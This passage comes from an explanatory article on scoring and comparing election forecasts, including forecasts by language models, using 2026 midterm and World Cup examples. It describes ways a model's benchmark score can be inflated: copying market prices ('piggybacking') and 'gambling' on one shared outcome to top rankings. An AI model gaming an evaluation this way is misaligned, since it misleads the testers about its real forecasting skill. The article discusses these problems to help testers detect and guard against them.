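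Good Judgment scored its panel and Polymarket on 16 of the 35 Senate races. Their average scores were 0.086 and 0.101, so the panel's skill relative to the market was 15 percent. If the other 19 seats were safe and both forecasters gave the favorites a 99 percent chance, scoring all 35 races would have reduced the averages to 0.039 and 0.046, and the skill would still be 15 percent.

A few races determine most of these averages. Neither forecaster expected Democrats to win South Carolina. The panel gave their candidate a 30 percent chance, and that race accounts for more than a third of the panel's total score. Good Judgment published its figures before Alaska had a winner, and said the averages would be 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican held the seat. Peltola won, so the lower figures stand, but a loss in that one race out of 16 would have raised the panel's average by a quarter.

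A sealed plan that defines the close races as "the toss-ups" isn't specific enough, because handicappers disagree about which races those are. On the eve of the midterms, the Cook Political Report rated six Senate races as toss-ups (Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas), while Sabato's Crystal Ball had none (Morris and Marriner, 2026, *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*).

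### Vote shares and whole distributions

Simulated voters and polls produce vote shares, which need different scores from probabilities. The mean error keeps the sign of each miss, so it shows whether forecasts lean toward one party. If a model puts Democrats 4 points too high in half the states and 4 points too low in the other half, its mean error is zero. Its mean absolute error, which ignores the sign, is 4 points. The root mean squared error squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. Five misses of 2 points each give a mean absolute error and a root mean squared error of 2 points. Four perfect forecasts and one miss of 10 points also give a mean absolute error of 2 points, but a root mean squared error of 4.5.

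The tester also has to state whether the error is measured on vote share or on margin. In a two-party race, a forecast that is 2 points too high on one candidate's share is 4 points off on the margin, so a simulation scored on shares would look twice as accurate as an equally good poll scored on margins.

None of these measures uses the forecaster's uncertainty. Ebanks and colleagues warn readers of their own election forecasts not to evaluate the point estimates without it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) includes it by scoring the whole distribution. If *F*(*x*) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of *x* or lower, and *y* is the actual result, then

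CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*,

where 1[*x* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. For any single *x*, the squared term is an ordinary Brier score for the question "Will the result be *x* or lower?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible *x*. Like the Brier score, it is proper and lower is better. Its unit is the same as the forecast's, and for a forecast without any uncertainty it equals the absolute error.

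In August, FiftyPlusOne forecast that Democrats would win the national House vote by 7 points, plus or minus 5. The actual margin was about 14. If the 5 points meant a 95 percent range, the standard deviation was about 2.5 points, and if they meant one standard deviation it was 5. With a bell curve, the scores are:

| Forecast | CRPS if the margin is 7 | CRPS if the margin is 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 7 | 0 | 7 |
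| 7, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 7, standard deviation 5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one when the central estimate is right and worse when it is far off. To get a distribution from a language model, the tester can ask for the margins that the result has a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of staying below, then join the points. The tester should not use the spread between random samples of simulated voters as the forecast's uncertainty, because that spread shrinks toward zero as the samples grow, even if the simulation is 5 points off.

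### Contests with several parties

For a race with several candidates, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every candidate. If a forecaster gives three candidates 40, 35 and 25 percent and the first one wins, the score is 0.6² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.545. In a two-way race this version counts the same miss twice, so Polymarket's 76 percent would score 0.115 instead of 0.058. A tester who takes a rival's score from a publication has to check which version it is. The log score avoids this ambiguity because it depends only on the probability given to the winner.

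Small parties can distort average vote-share errors, just as safe seats distort Brier scores. Suppose 20 parties run, and a forecast misses each of the four large ones by 3 points and each of the 16 tiny ones by 0.1. The mean absolute error is only 0.7 points. Half the sum of the absolute errors, here 6.8 percent, is a better summary because it gives the percentage of votes that the forecast assigned to the wrong party.

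### Seat totals

Adding up a model's probabilities for individual races gives the expected number of seats, but not the chance of a majority, which depends on how correlated the races are. Democrats needed to gain four Senate seats for a majority. Suppose they had a 65 percent chance in each of seven Republican-held seats, no chance in the others, and were certain to keep all their own. The expected gain would be 4.55 seats whether or not the races were correlated. The chance of gaining at least four would be 80 percent if the races were independent, but 65 percent if all seven went the same way. A tester who multiplied the separate probabilities as though the races were independent would produce an overconfident forecast and wrongly attribute the error to the model.

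The House and Senate results are also linked. Before the vote, Metaculus' *2026 US Midterm Elections* gave Democrats a 95.8 percent chance of winning the House and a 72.1 percent chance of winning the Senate. If the two results were independent, the chance of a Democratic Senate with a Republican House would have been 3 percent. The site's forecasters put it at 0.1 percent, and gave Democrats a 72.0 percent chance of winning both chambers. It makes sense to score the four combinations as one question, since scoring each chamber separately can't show whether a forecaster understood this link.

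The tester can ask the model directly for the chance of a majority and a distribution of seats, then compare the middle of that distribution with the sum of its race probabilities. A large gap means the model's answers are inconsistent. The tester can instead simulate the election from the race probabilities with an error shared across races, as poll-based forecasts do. Morris and Marriner did this with the handicappers' ratings, running 20,000 simulations for each handicapper and taking the size of the shared error from past midterms.

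Seat totals should have their own score, because a forecast can be right about which party wins control and badly wrong about the size of its majority. The three handicappers' ratings all implied that Democrats were nearly certain to win the House, with medians of 235, 236 and 241 seats. Democrats won at least 258. FiftyPlusOne's August forecast gave them an 85 percent chance of winning the House, which earns a good score of 0.02. But Democrats exceeded the top of its ranges for the House vote (12 points), House seats (253) and Senate seats (55). A single national swing toward Democrats probably explains all three misses, so they count as roughly one mistake. The CRPS also works for seats, with a sum over seat totals in place of the integral.

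### Averaging over the campaign

A forecaster who updates daily has a hundred or more scores for each race, and their average depends on the dates it covers. Morris averaged the midterm chamber forecasts from late May and found that FiftyPlusOne had given Democrats a 57 percent chance of winning the Senate, compared with 52 percent on Polymarket and 51 percent on Kalshi. But FiftyPlusOne only released its model on August 3, so its forecasts from the first two months of that average were not public at the time. A fair comparison starts once every forecaster in it has published.

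The tester should also score each day's forecast and then average the scores, instead of scoring the average probability. If Democrats won, a forecaster who gave them 57 percent every day would have an average score of 0.185. One who gave them 40 percent in the first half of the period and 74 percent in the second would have the same average probability but an average score of 0.214.

A single campaign average can hide when each forecaster scored best, which is the most useful information. Markets were strongest at the end of the 2026 campaign, so an average dominated by summer days favors a statistical model, while a final-week average favors the market. Publishing a separate score for each planned forecast date avoids having to choose between these averages.

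### Which scores to publish

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. For elections, the Brier score is the best main measure because it is strictly proper and one overconfident miss can't dominate the average over only 35 races. The main result should be the model's skill relative to the market price or poll-based forecast from the same moment, calculated over every race on the fixed list, with close races also reported separately. The capped log score should be reported alongside it as a check on overconfidence. If the two scores rank the forecasters differently, the cause is probably one or two confident mistakes, and the tester should name those races.

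Calibration is worth reporting for House races, where each group of forecasts can contain dozens of seats. With 35 Senate races, most groups would have three or four, too few to separate poor calibration from luck. For vote shares, the mean absolute error on the margin can be compared with that of polls, and the mean error shows whether the model leaned toward one party. A model that gives ranges should also get a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for vote margins and for seats.

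The most useful thing to publish is the file of probabilities, with one row for each race, date and forecaster. Readers who prefer another score, reference or list of close races can then recompute the results.

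## How much a few elections can show

A forecaster can rank first in one election by luck. To judge how far to trust a ranking, a tester can calculate how many elections it would take to distinguish a better forecaster's advantage from luck.

### The number of elections needed

Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is *p*. Forecaster A states *p*, and forecaster B states a different probability, *q*. If the outcome is *y* (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), B's Brier score exceeds A's by

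(*q* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = (*q* − *p*)(*q* + *p* − 2*y*).

Over many such elections *y* averages *p*, so the gap averages (*q* − *p*)². The gap varies between elections only because *y* does. The standard deviation of *y* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the gap's is 2|*q* − *p*|√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

Averaging over *n* independent elections divides that standard deviation by √*n*, which gives the standard error. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The expected gap reaches that threshold when

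*n* = 4 × 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*q* − *p*)².

If the true chance is 60 percent in every election, a forecaster who always states 60 beats a rival who always states 50 by an average of 0.01 in Brier score, but the standard deviation of that gap is 0.098. It takes about 370 independent elections to tell the two apart. FiftyPlusOne's and Polymarket's final forecasts put the chance of a Democratic Senate at 79 and 76 percent. If 79 was right, it would take about 2,800 independent elections to show it, and Senate elections are held every two years.

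These figures are still optimistic. With exactly that many elections, the observed gap has only an even chance of passing the threshold, because it falls below its expected value about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent means replacing 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84, which roughly doubles the number of elections needed.

| True chance | Rival's forecast | Elections for an even chance of detecting the gap | Elections for an 80% chance |
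|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 60 | 130 |
| 95% | 90% | 290 | 600 |
| 60% | 50% | 370 | 750 |
| 79% | 76% | 2,800 | 5,800 |

Halving the disagreement between two forecasters quadruples the number of elections needed to tell which is better. Very large errors show up much sooner. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls that in 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30 percent chance, The New York Times 15 percent, and some forecasters about 1 percent. Trump's victory was 30 times as likely under the 30 percent forecast as under the 1 percent one, which is good reason to distrust the forecasters who gave him 1 percent. It is much weaker evidence for FiveThirtyEight over the Times, a comparison Gelman calls "just one roll of the dice", because the victory was only twice as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast.

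### The argument that it takes decades

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how many presidential elections a skilled forecaster would need to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of a pundit who calls each election by flipping a coin. A forecaster who calls 75 percent of elections correctly, as FiveThirtyEight did over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. One who calls 55 percent correctly needs 559 elections.

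They also compared forecasters who state probabilities. If the favorite's true chance is always 89 percent, a forecaster who states 89 needs seven elections to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead of one who states 50, but 647 elections (2,588 years) to have the same chance against one who states 85. The formula above gives nearly the same answers, 7 and 662, with 1.96 replaced by 1.645, the number of standard errors that corresponds to a 95 percent chance.

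Scoring forecasts state by state reduces the number of elections needed to tell them apart, but it can still take more than 20. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, so that its forecast was correct by construction, and compared other forecasts with it. Using state-by-state Brier scores, they needed 21 elections to distinguish The Economist's forecast from the correct one and 22 to distinguish prices on the PredictIt exchange from it. Using the average error in electoral votes, they needed 44 elections for PredictIt and more than 1,000 for The Economist. A forecast can also do better on the average state but worse on the national result, because a few large swing states decide the presidency.

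Real election results have not settled which method is more accurate either. Poll-based forecasts came closer than the average fundamentals model to the national popular vote in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals models came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the average error was 0.9 points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 points for the fundamentals models.

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, agrees that the data are scarce but objects to using a coin-flipping pundit as the benchmark. Nobody would have called the 1984 or 1996 election a toss-up, and counting only correct winners gives forecasters no credit for knowing how far ahead the favorite was. Gelman would score the predicted vote margin instead. In the same post, Morris, who was then at FiveThirtyEight, suggests a tougher benchmark, a "smarter pundit" who expects each state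 to vote roughly as it did last time. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had been right 85 percent of the time since 1980 could not be shown to beat the coin-flipper until 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would be even harder to beat.

Gelman has the stronger argument about coins, since a forecaster who knows that Wyoming votes Republican will beat one who guesses. But both sides agree on a point that matters more for language models, which is that choosing between reasonable forecasts from their accuracy alone is, in Gelman's words, "essentially impossible". A model that uses the polls will usually differ from a poll-based forecast by a few points, so a comparison between them belongs in the lower rows of the table above.

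### Why races on one night are not independent

The 2026 midterms decided 470 House and Senate races, more than the 370 in the first example. They would count as 470 separate elections only if the errors in different races were independent, and the errors were plainly connected. The final national polls put the Democrats' lead at about 9 points, when the actual margin was about 14. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) compared the final polling averages with the results in races that had counted at least 95 percent of their votes. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If each miss had been independent and equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 230.

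Polls for the Senate and the House each missed by an average of 3.3 points and polls for governor by 3.2, which also suggests a common cause. Morris blames pollsters' models of who is likely to vote, especially those that rely heavily on past voting. In Morris's own polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, so the pollsters seem to have reached the right people but given some of them too little weight. This is one pollster's analysis, and Morris notes that it would miss some kinds of bias, such as Trump voters who switched parties being less willing to answer surveys. Whatever the cause, a tester can see that one mistake affected nearly every race.

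The rival forecasts shared the polls' error. Fisher (2026) pointed out on election day, in *US midterms 2026*, that the poll-based forecasts and the prediction markets all drew, directly or indirectly, on the same polls and their past errors. A language model that leaned Democratic for any reason, including a bias in its training text, therefore had a good chance of beating all of them at once, so beating five such rivals is not five independent pieces of evidence. The same lean would have hurt the model in 2016 and 2020, when the polls underestimated Republicans.

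Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how much correlated races are worth. Suppose a forecaster's accuracy has variance *σ*² in one race, and any two races on the same night have correlation *ρ*. After *T* elections with *N* races each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) ÷ (*N* × *T*) + *σ*²*ρ* ÷ *T*.

Adding races shrinks only the part that contains *N*. The rest shrinks only with more elections. For a single election, the number of independent races that would give the same variance is

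effective sample size = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With 16 races and a correlation of 0.5, that is 16 ÷ 8.5, or about two.

| Correlation between races | 16 races | 35 races | 435 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 35 | 435 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.33 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1 ÷ *ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.5, adding every House race to 16 Senate races barely increases it. Nobody can measure the correlation well from one election night, and 0.5 is probably too high. If half of the variance in polling errors comes from a national error shared by all states, the errors in two states have a correlation of 0.5, but the winners of two toss-up races have a correlation of only about 0.33. At that correlation, 16 races provide as much information as nearly three independent races.

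When two forecasters are compared, the correlation that matters is between the gaps in their scores from race to race, and it depends on how they disagree. If one is more optimistic about Democrats in every race, a national swing pushes every gap the same way. If it is more optimistic in half the races and less in the other half, the swing helps it in some and hurts it in others, and much of the shared error cancels. The tester can compute the average signed difference between the two forecasts before the election. The further it is from zero, the more the comparison depends on the national result.

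### Sixteen Senate races

Good Judgment's panel beat Polymarket by 0.086 to 0.101 over 16 Senate races, but results from one night can settle little. Good Judgment did the grading itself, published the result the day after the vote, and sells the panel's forecasts to subscribers. It does not explain in the post why it covers these 16 races out of 35. The company was more explicit about its selection in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, an earlier comparison on central-bank decisions, which included every meeting and day for which both sources had a forecast.

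The Senate scores assumed that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win Alaska. The state certified her victory on November 23, by 50.1 percent to 45.8, so the scores need no correction (Gooding 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*). She had passed 50 percent on first choices, so Alaska didn't need ranked-choice rounds.

The gap of 0.015 per race adds up to 0.24 over the 16 races. Good Judgment gives both sets of odds for five of them, all of which Democrats won:

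| Race | Panel's chance for the Democrat | Polymarket's | Panel's gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

Iowa alone accounts for about two fifths of the panel's total lead of 0.24 over Polymarket. The five races together account for 0.25, so Polymarket was slightly ahead across the other eleven combined. If the Republican had won Iowa, the panel's lead would have shrunk to 0.06. If Republicans had also held South Carolina, Polymarket would have finished first.

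The panel gained in five races, each time by giving the Democrat better odds than Polymarket did. Democrats beat their polls almost everywhere that year, so these gains are closer to one correct judgment than to five. In Alaska, Polymarket gained from the same national swing. The scores that Good Judgment published for each possible winner there imply that the panel gave Peltola about 68 percent and Polymarket gave her about 73 percent.

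The six results favor the panel over Polymarket, but far too weakly to establish that it forecasts better. If the races were independent, the chance of six Democratic wins would be the product of the six probabilities, which is 1.7 times as high under the panel's odds as under Polymarket's. If instead one national swing decided everything, so that any swing large enough to win South Carolina also won the other five, the chance of all six wins would be the chance of winning South Carolina. The panel put that at 30 percent and Polymarket at 26, a ratio of only 1.15. A further reason for caution is that a company whose panel had lost to Polymarket would have had little reason to write the post.

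### Betting on a shared outcome

Correlated races also let a reckless forecaster reach the top of a ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that forecasts political and economic events of 2025 in September 2024, when many of those events depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each event's probability under a Trump win and under a Harris win, then averages the two. A gambler treats one winner as certain and forecasts everything else accordingly. If the election is a toss-up, the gambler has a 50% chance of outscoring every honest forecaster across the full set of events.

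Paleka and colleagues reduce this to coins. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a long series of further flips comes up heads two thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, only one third. Before any flips, the honest forecast for each is 50 percent. They use the log score, but the Brier score leads to the same ranking:

| Forecast for every flip | Expected score if the hidden coin is heads | If it is tails | Average |
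|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 33% | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but a larger test makes it less likely to finish first. With only a few flips, the honest forecaster sometimes wins by luck, while with thousands, one of the gamblers is almost certain to win. For the midterms, the hidden coin is the national swing and the flips are the close races. Testing on all 435 House seats identifies very precisely which gambler guessed the swing correctly, but it is weak evidence of who would do so again.

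The honest forecaster would also look badly calibrated if it were judged on one election. If Democrats win two thirds of the races it put at 50 percent, its calibration chart shows a large error, even though no better forecast was possible without knowing the swing.

Paleka and colleagues find it unclear whether current language models gamble in this way, because the models often answer related questions inconsistently. But a model whose partisan lean happens to match the year's swing gains the same advantage without using that strategy. Sealing the forecasts in advance doesn't prevent this, because the gamble is made before the vote.

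### Counting elections instead of races

The tester can at least avoid overstating certainty. The usual margin of error comes from repeatedly drawing races at random and measuring how much the score gap varies. This treats races as independent, so the margin is too narrow when one swing has moved them all. Drawing whole elections instead keeps races from the same night together.

Suppose a model and a market forecast 35 Senate races in each of five elections, with these invented results:

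| Election | Model's average advantage over the market (Brier score) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.030 |
| 2 | +0.020 |
| 3 | −0.015 |
| 4 | +0.010 |
| 5 | −0.005 |

The average advantage is 0.008. The standard error calculated from the five election averages is 0.0082, so the advantage is about one standard error, which is very weak evidence that it is real. If the gap in a single race has a standard deviation of 0.05, treating all 175 races as independent gives a standard error of 0.0038, which makes the advantage look significant at 2.1 standard errors. But the election averages vary much more than they would if the races were independent.

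Even resampling whole elections is unreliable with so few of them, as a cruder test shows. If the model and the market were equally good, each election would be as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that the same side wins all five would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 percent, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. With six elections the chance falls to about 3 percent, so a comparison over fewer than six cannot reach significance on this test, however large the gaps are. Six US national elections span ten years, and no language model has stayed in use for nearly that long. Such a record could support a claim only about a method, such as giving the newest model a fixed set of polls and a fixed prompt, and the method would have to stay the same while the models changed.

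Testing on several elections is also the best way to keep a model from scoring well by gambling on the national swing. A model that is right about the swing half the time has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right in four elections. The as-of dates must move forward with the questions, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. If forecasts for 2025 and 2026 both date from September 2024, both depend on the still unknown presidential result, and the two test periods are really one. Paleka and colleagues also point to the practice in finance of reporting how much a strategy's returns vary alongside their average. Election testers can similarly publish a separate score for each election, which would show whether a model is making large bets.

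This defense fails if the tester tries many models and reports one. If 16 models each bet at random on four elections, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 64 percent. As with prompt tuning, the remedy is to publish the scores of every model tried and name the main one in advance.

### Where more evidence can come from

Gelman's proposal to score vote margins gets more out of each race. The same reasoning as for the Brier score applies. Suppose forecaster A expects the right margin, B's expectation is off by *δ* points, and results scatter around the true expectation with a standard deviation of *σ*. B's squared error is then worse than A's by *δ*² on average, with a standard deviation of 2*δσ*, and the number of elections needed is

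*n* = 4 × 1.96² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*².

With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 60 percent chance of winning corresponds to an expected lead of 1.27 points. Distinguishing that forecast from a forecast of a tie takes about 240 elections using the margin, compared with 370 using only the winner. That is fewer, but the test would still take centuries. The reduction is much larger in safe seats. If a candidate's true chance is 95 percent and a rival forecast gives 99 percent, it takes about 460 elections to tell the two apart by the winner and 33 by the margin.

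Scoring margins has two drawbacks. Margin errors are more strongly correlated across races than errors in picking winners, because a national error shifts every margin but changes the predicted winner only in close races. Also, most readers want to know who will win, and a model that predicts the margin in Wyoming very well may still be poor at picking the winner in Iowa. A good compromise is to score margins in all races and probabilities in the close ones, and to report any disagreement between the two as a finding.

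Adding other races from the same night helps less than their number suggests. Polls for governor missed by nearly the same amount as polls for the Senate in 2026, so those races mostly repeat the same evidence. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) tests a model on presidential, Senate and governor races from 2004 to 2022, but that period includes only ten national election nights. State elections in odd-numbered years are better because each has its own news and polling errors, but there are very few.

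Forecast errors should be less correlated across primaries than across general elections, because primaries take place on many different dates and a national swing between the parties can't decide a contest within one party. Forecasters also tend to disagree more about primaries, which reduces the number of races needed to compare them. A disagreement of 20 points takes about 60 races to settle, while one of 3 points takes thousands. But primaries test a different skill. Gelman notes that voters choose among several candidates of the same party with similar positions, so party loyalty, the best guide to a general election, doesn't help predict the result. Grimmer and colleagues similarly warn against inferring skill in presidential elections from success in congressional races or sports.

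Elections in other countries are the most promising source of independent results, because a mistake by American pollsters has no effect on polls in Brazil or South Korea. Each country's national election adds roughly one independent result, and a tester could collect dozens within the working life of a model. However, these results test the broader question of whether the model forecasts elections well in general. The model's training data may contain much less about a small country's politics, and the market there may be thin or missing, so both the model and its rivals will vary in quality between countries. Gelman also notes that US presidential elections are predictable months in advance, but that this isn't true of elections in every country. A tester who cares about the midterms could use foreign elections to rule out a poor method, then treat the American result as a small additional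 sample.

Repeating a forecast on many dates adds no elections, so FiftyPlusOne's 95 straight days ahead of Kalshi count as one result. Many dates do make it possible to check whether the forecast moves sensibly. If a forecaster uses information properly, today's probability should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, because any change the forecaster could predict should already be in today's number. Such a series is called a *martingale*. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) concludes that a swing from 90 percent to 10 is possible but should be very rare. A forecast that stands at 90 percent should later fall to 10 at most one time in nine.

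The same property limits the total amount of movement. In a proper series that starts at probability *x* and ends at 0 or 1, the squared daily changes add up to *x*(1 − *x*) on average, which is 0.25 for a race that starts even. A language model whose answer jumps back and forth by 10 points every day for 90 days accumulates 0.90. Such a model is probably reacting to noise in the news or varying randomly between runs. Gelman estimates that a 10-point change in a presidential candidate's chance of winning corresponds to a swing of only about 0.4 points in the national vote, which is too small for polls to detect from one day to the next. However, a model that answers 50 percent every day until the result comes in also passes this check, with a total of exactly 0.25.

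Daily forecasts can also be tested against market prices. The economist Rajiv Sethi, whose reply Gelman's post also quotes, points to a test in which a virtual trader starts with a budget, bets on a prediction market according to a model's forecasts, and adjusts its holdings as forecasts and prices change. Its profit measures how much better the forecasts were than the prices. Researchers ran the test on forecasts by The Economist and FiveThirtyEight for the 2020 presidential election and the congressional elections of 2020 and 2022. Because the trader can sell before election day, each price movement provides some evidence before the votes are counted. But a trader that holds Democratic contracts through a good year for Democrats will still profit from the one national swing, so the tester should report the profit from each election separately, as with any other score.

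## Telling forecasting skill from copying polls and prices

A model whose forecasts are sealed before the vote can't use the result, but it can still copy other people's forecasts. Suppose a chatbot with web search reads on November 2 that Polymarket gives Democrats a 76 percent chance of winning the Senate, and answers "76 percent". Its Brier score will equal Polymarket's whatever happens. The chatbot has added no information to the market price, even though nothing has leaked and a headline that AI matches the betting markets would be accurate.

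A model can copy human forecasts, which Paleka and colleagues call piggybacking. This makes comparing a model with a market circular, because the model can copy the market's forecast. It can do so without a search engine. On the forecasting site Manifold, for example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons, so a model could have picked up their forecasts in training.

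GPT-4.5's widely cited result on ForecastBench may come largely from copying market prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) ranked it as the most accurate model on the benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw alongside the questions. Good Judgment competes with such models, but it took the figure from ForecastBench's developers.

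### Four models and a bookmaker

The cleanest demonstration comes from soccer. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. They used the models' ordinary apps, with web search, about 24 hours before each kickoff. Each model gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes. The researchers compared these with probabilities derived from a bookmaker's odds.

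The four models had the same favorite in 92 percent of the matches, and their probabilities correlated with the bookmaker's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the Brier score summed over all three outcomes, the bookmaker scored 0.469, Claude and Grok 0.471, ChatGPT 0.473 and Gemini 0.483, so copying the bookmaker's odds would have beaten all four models.

Ding and colleagues conclude that the models were, roughly speaking, "reading and lightly re-expressing the same price". That is probably right for Claude, which cited the odds in every forecast, and for ChatGPT, which cited them in 92 percent of its forecasts. It is less certain for Gemini, which cited the odds in only 12 percent of its forecasts but still stayed close to them. Gemini may have used the odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar numbers by judging the strength of the teams, which the odds also reflect.

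Forecasts can also converge without copying. The six models that Li and colleagues tested answered from memory, yet their errors on questions from after the training cutoff had an average correlation of 0.62. A high correlation with the market is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of copying. In elections, the tester should calculate this correlation on close races only, since forecasts for safe seats agree anyway.

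*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a second World Cup study, had a similar result with a different method. Six models with web search picked the outcome of every match. On average they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for always picking the bookmaker's favorite. Each model picked the favorite in 86 to 90 percent of matches, which left only 10 to 15 matches in which it could do better or worse than the bookmaker. The best model, Claude, got two more matches right than always picking the favorite would have. A majority vote of the six was right 65.4 percent of the time, so combining them barely helped.

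This study is weaker evidence of copying, because the researchers put a bookmaker's line in every prompt and asked for picks instead of probabilities. But it shows that picks from other companies' models, including Kimi and GLM, also agree with the odds.

### Ten chatbots and the Senate

The closest election counterpart is Wheeler's informal test of ten chatbots. All ten predicted that Democrats would win the Senate after reading the polls, the markets and Wheeler's own model, while six predicted a Republican win without those sources. Wheeler describes the unanimous forecasts as effectively a single opinion.

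The change suggests that the chatbots depended on what they read, but it is weak evidence of how much. The chatbots gave no probabilities, so a move from a 49 to a 51 percent chance of a Democratic Senate would count as a complete reversal. Wheeler told them to consult these sources, so the test can't show whether they would have relied on them without that instruction. Because all the sources were removed at once, the test also can't show whether the polls, the prices or Wheeler's model caused the change.

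The Republican answers weren't foolish either, since most of the academic forecasts in *PS*, made by July, also expected a Republican majority. In October, the six chatbots may have given a forecast that was reasonable in the summer.

### Removing the sources

A better version of Wheeler's test removes sources one at a time, collects probabilities and repeats each run. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) came close to this on the same 104 World Cup matches. Seven models forecast every match with and without web search, under otherwise identical conditions. For forecasts made a day before kickoff, the average Brier score was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, a small improvement of 0.023 (95 percent range 0.004 to 0.040).

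Equal probabilities for the three outcomes would have scored 0.667, so memory alone accounted for about 85 percent of the models' improvement over guessing. A model that knows which teams are strong can come close to the odds without seeing them. With search, the models mentioned betting odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often, recent form 68 points more often, and injuries or lineups 53 points more often. Because the researchers removed web access as a whole, the study can't show which of these helped.

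Small differences between models in these studies are not very reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the seven models tested by Schröder and colleagues and the worst of the four tested by Ding and colleagues. Bookmakers' odds also scored differently, 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in the other, and that difference is more than ten times the gap between the bookmakers and the best model in either study. Schröder and colleagues used closing odds, which should be slightly better than the opening odds Ding and colleagues mostly used, so the studies probably recorded some odds or results differently.

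A model's memory helps much less when the answer depends on recent news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system of that name, includes a live test on 64 prediction-market questions that settled within days. With search, the system had a Brier score of 0.100. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50 percent every time. The researchers left market prices out of the prompt and blocked the main prediction-market sites, so the system couldn't look up prices there. Its score with search was slightly better than the market's 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show which is more accurate. News articles also quote market prices, so blocking the sites doesn't remove all of them from the search results.

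The same report scores the system on 1,750 questions that were still open, using the market price in place of the missing result. This is a reasonable way to check whether search brings a forecast closer to the consensus, but it can't show whether the system forecasts better than the market, because copying the market price exactly would get the best possible score.

For an election, the tester can save the polls, market prices, published forecasts and news on the day of the forecast, then run the model on different combinations. Removing one source at a time isn't enough, because the sources overlap. Suppose the scores came out like this (the numbers are invented):

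| What the model reads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| News, polls and prices | 0.10 |
| News and polls | 0.10 |
| News and prices | 0.10 |
| News only | 0.16 |

Polls and prices together account for the whole improvement of 0.06, but removing only one of them doesn't make the forecasts worse, because the model can use the other instead. Removing one source at a time therefore makes each look useless, so the tester should also start from news alone and add sources one by one. News articles need screening for sentences that quote polls or prices, or the "news only" run will contain both.

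Search logs help testers choose what to remove. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced what five models searched for, read and cited when voters asked about the 2026 Senate races. If the logs show that a model never opened a market page or an article that quoted market prices, the tester will learn nothing by removing prices.

A tester can also change a source instead of removing it. For example, they could lower the saved price for a Senate race from 76 cents to 66 in a separate run and keep everything else the same. A nine-point drop in the model's forecast would mean it is copying the price, while a two-point drop would mean the price is one piece of evidence among several. Unlike a correlation, this test measures the effect of the price directly.

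### The price at the same minute

A model that copies the current market price will only tie with the market if the tester records the price at the same moment, but it can appear skilled if the tester uses an older price. In the knockout rounds of the World Cup, three of the four models that Ding and colleagues tested scored better than the bookmaker (0.425 to 0.429 against 0.431, where lower is better). The bookmaker's scores were based on opening odds, which may have been older than the odds the models could read a day before kickoff. The differences are tiny and could be due to chance, but a model copying fresher odds would produce the same pattern.

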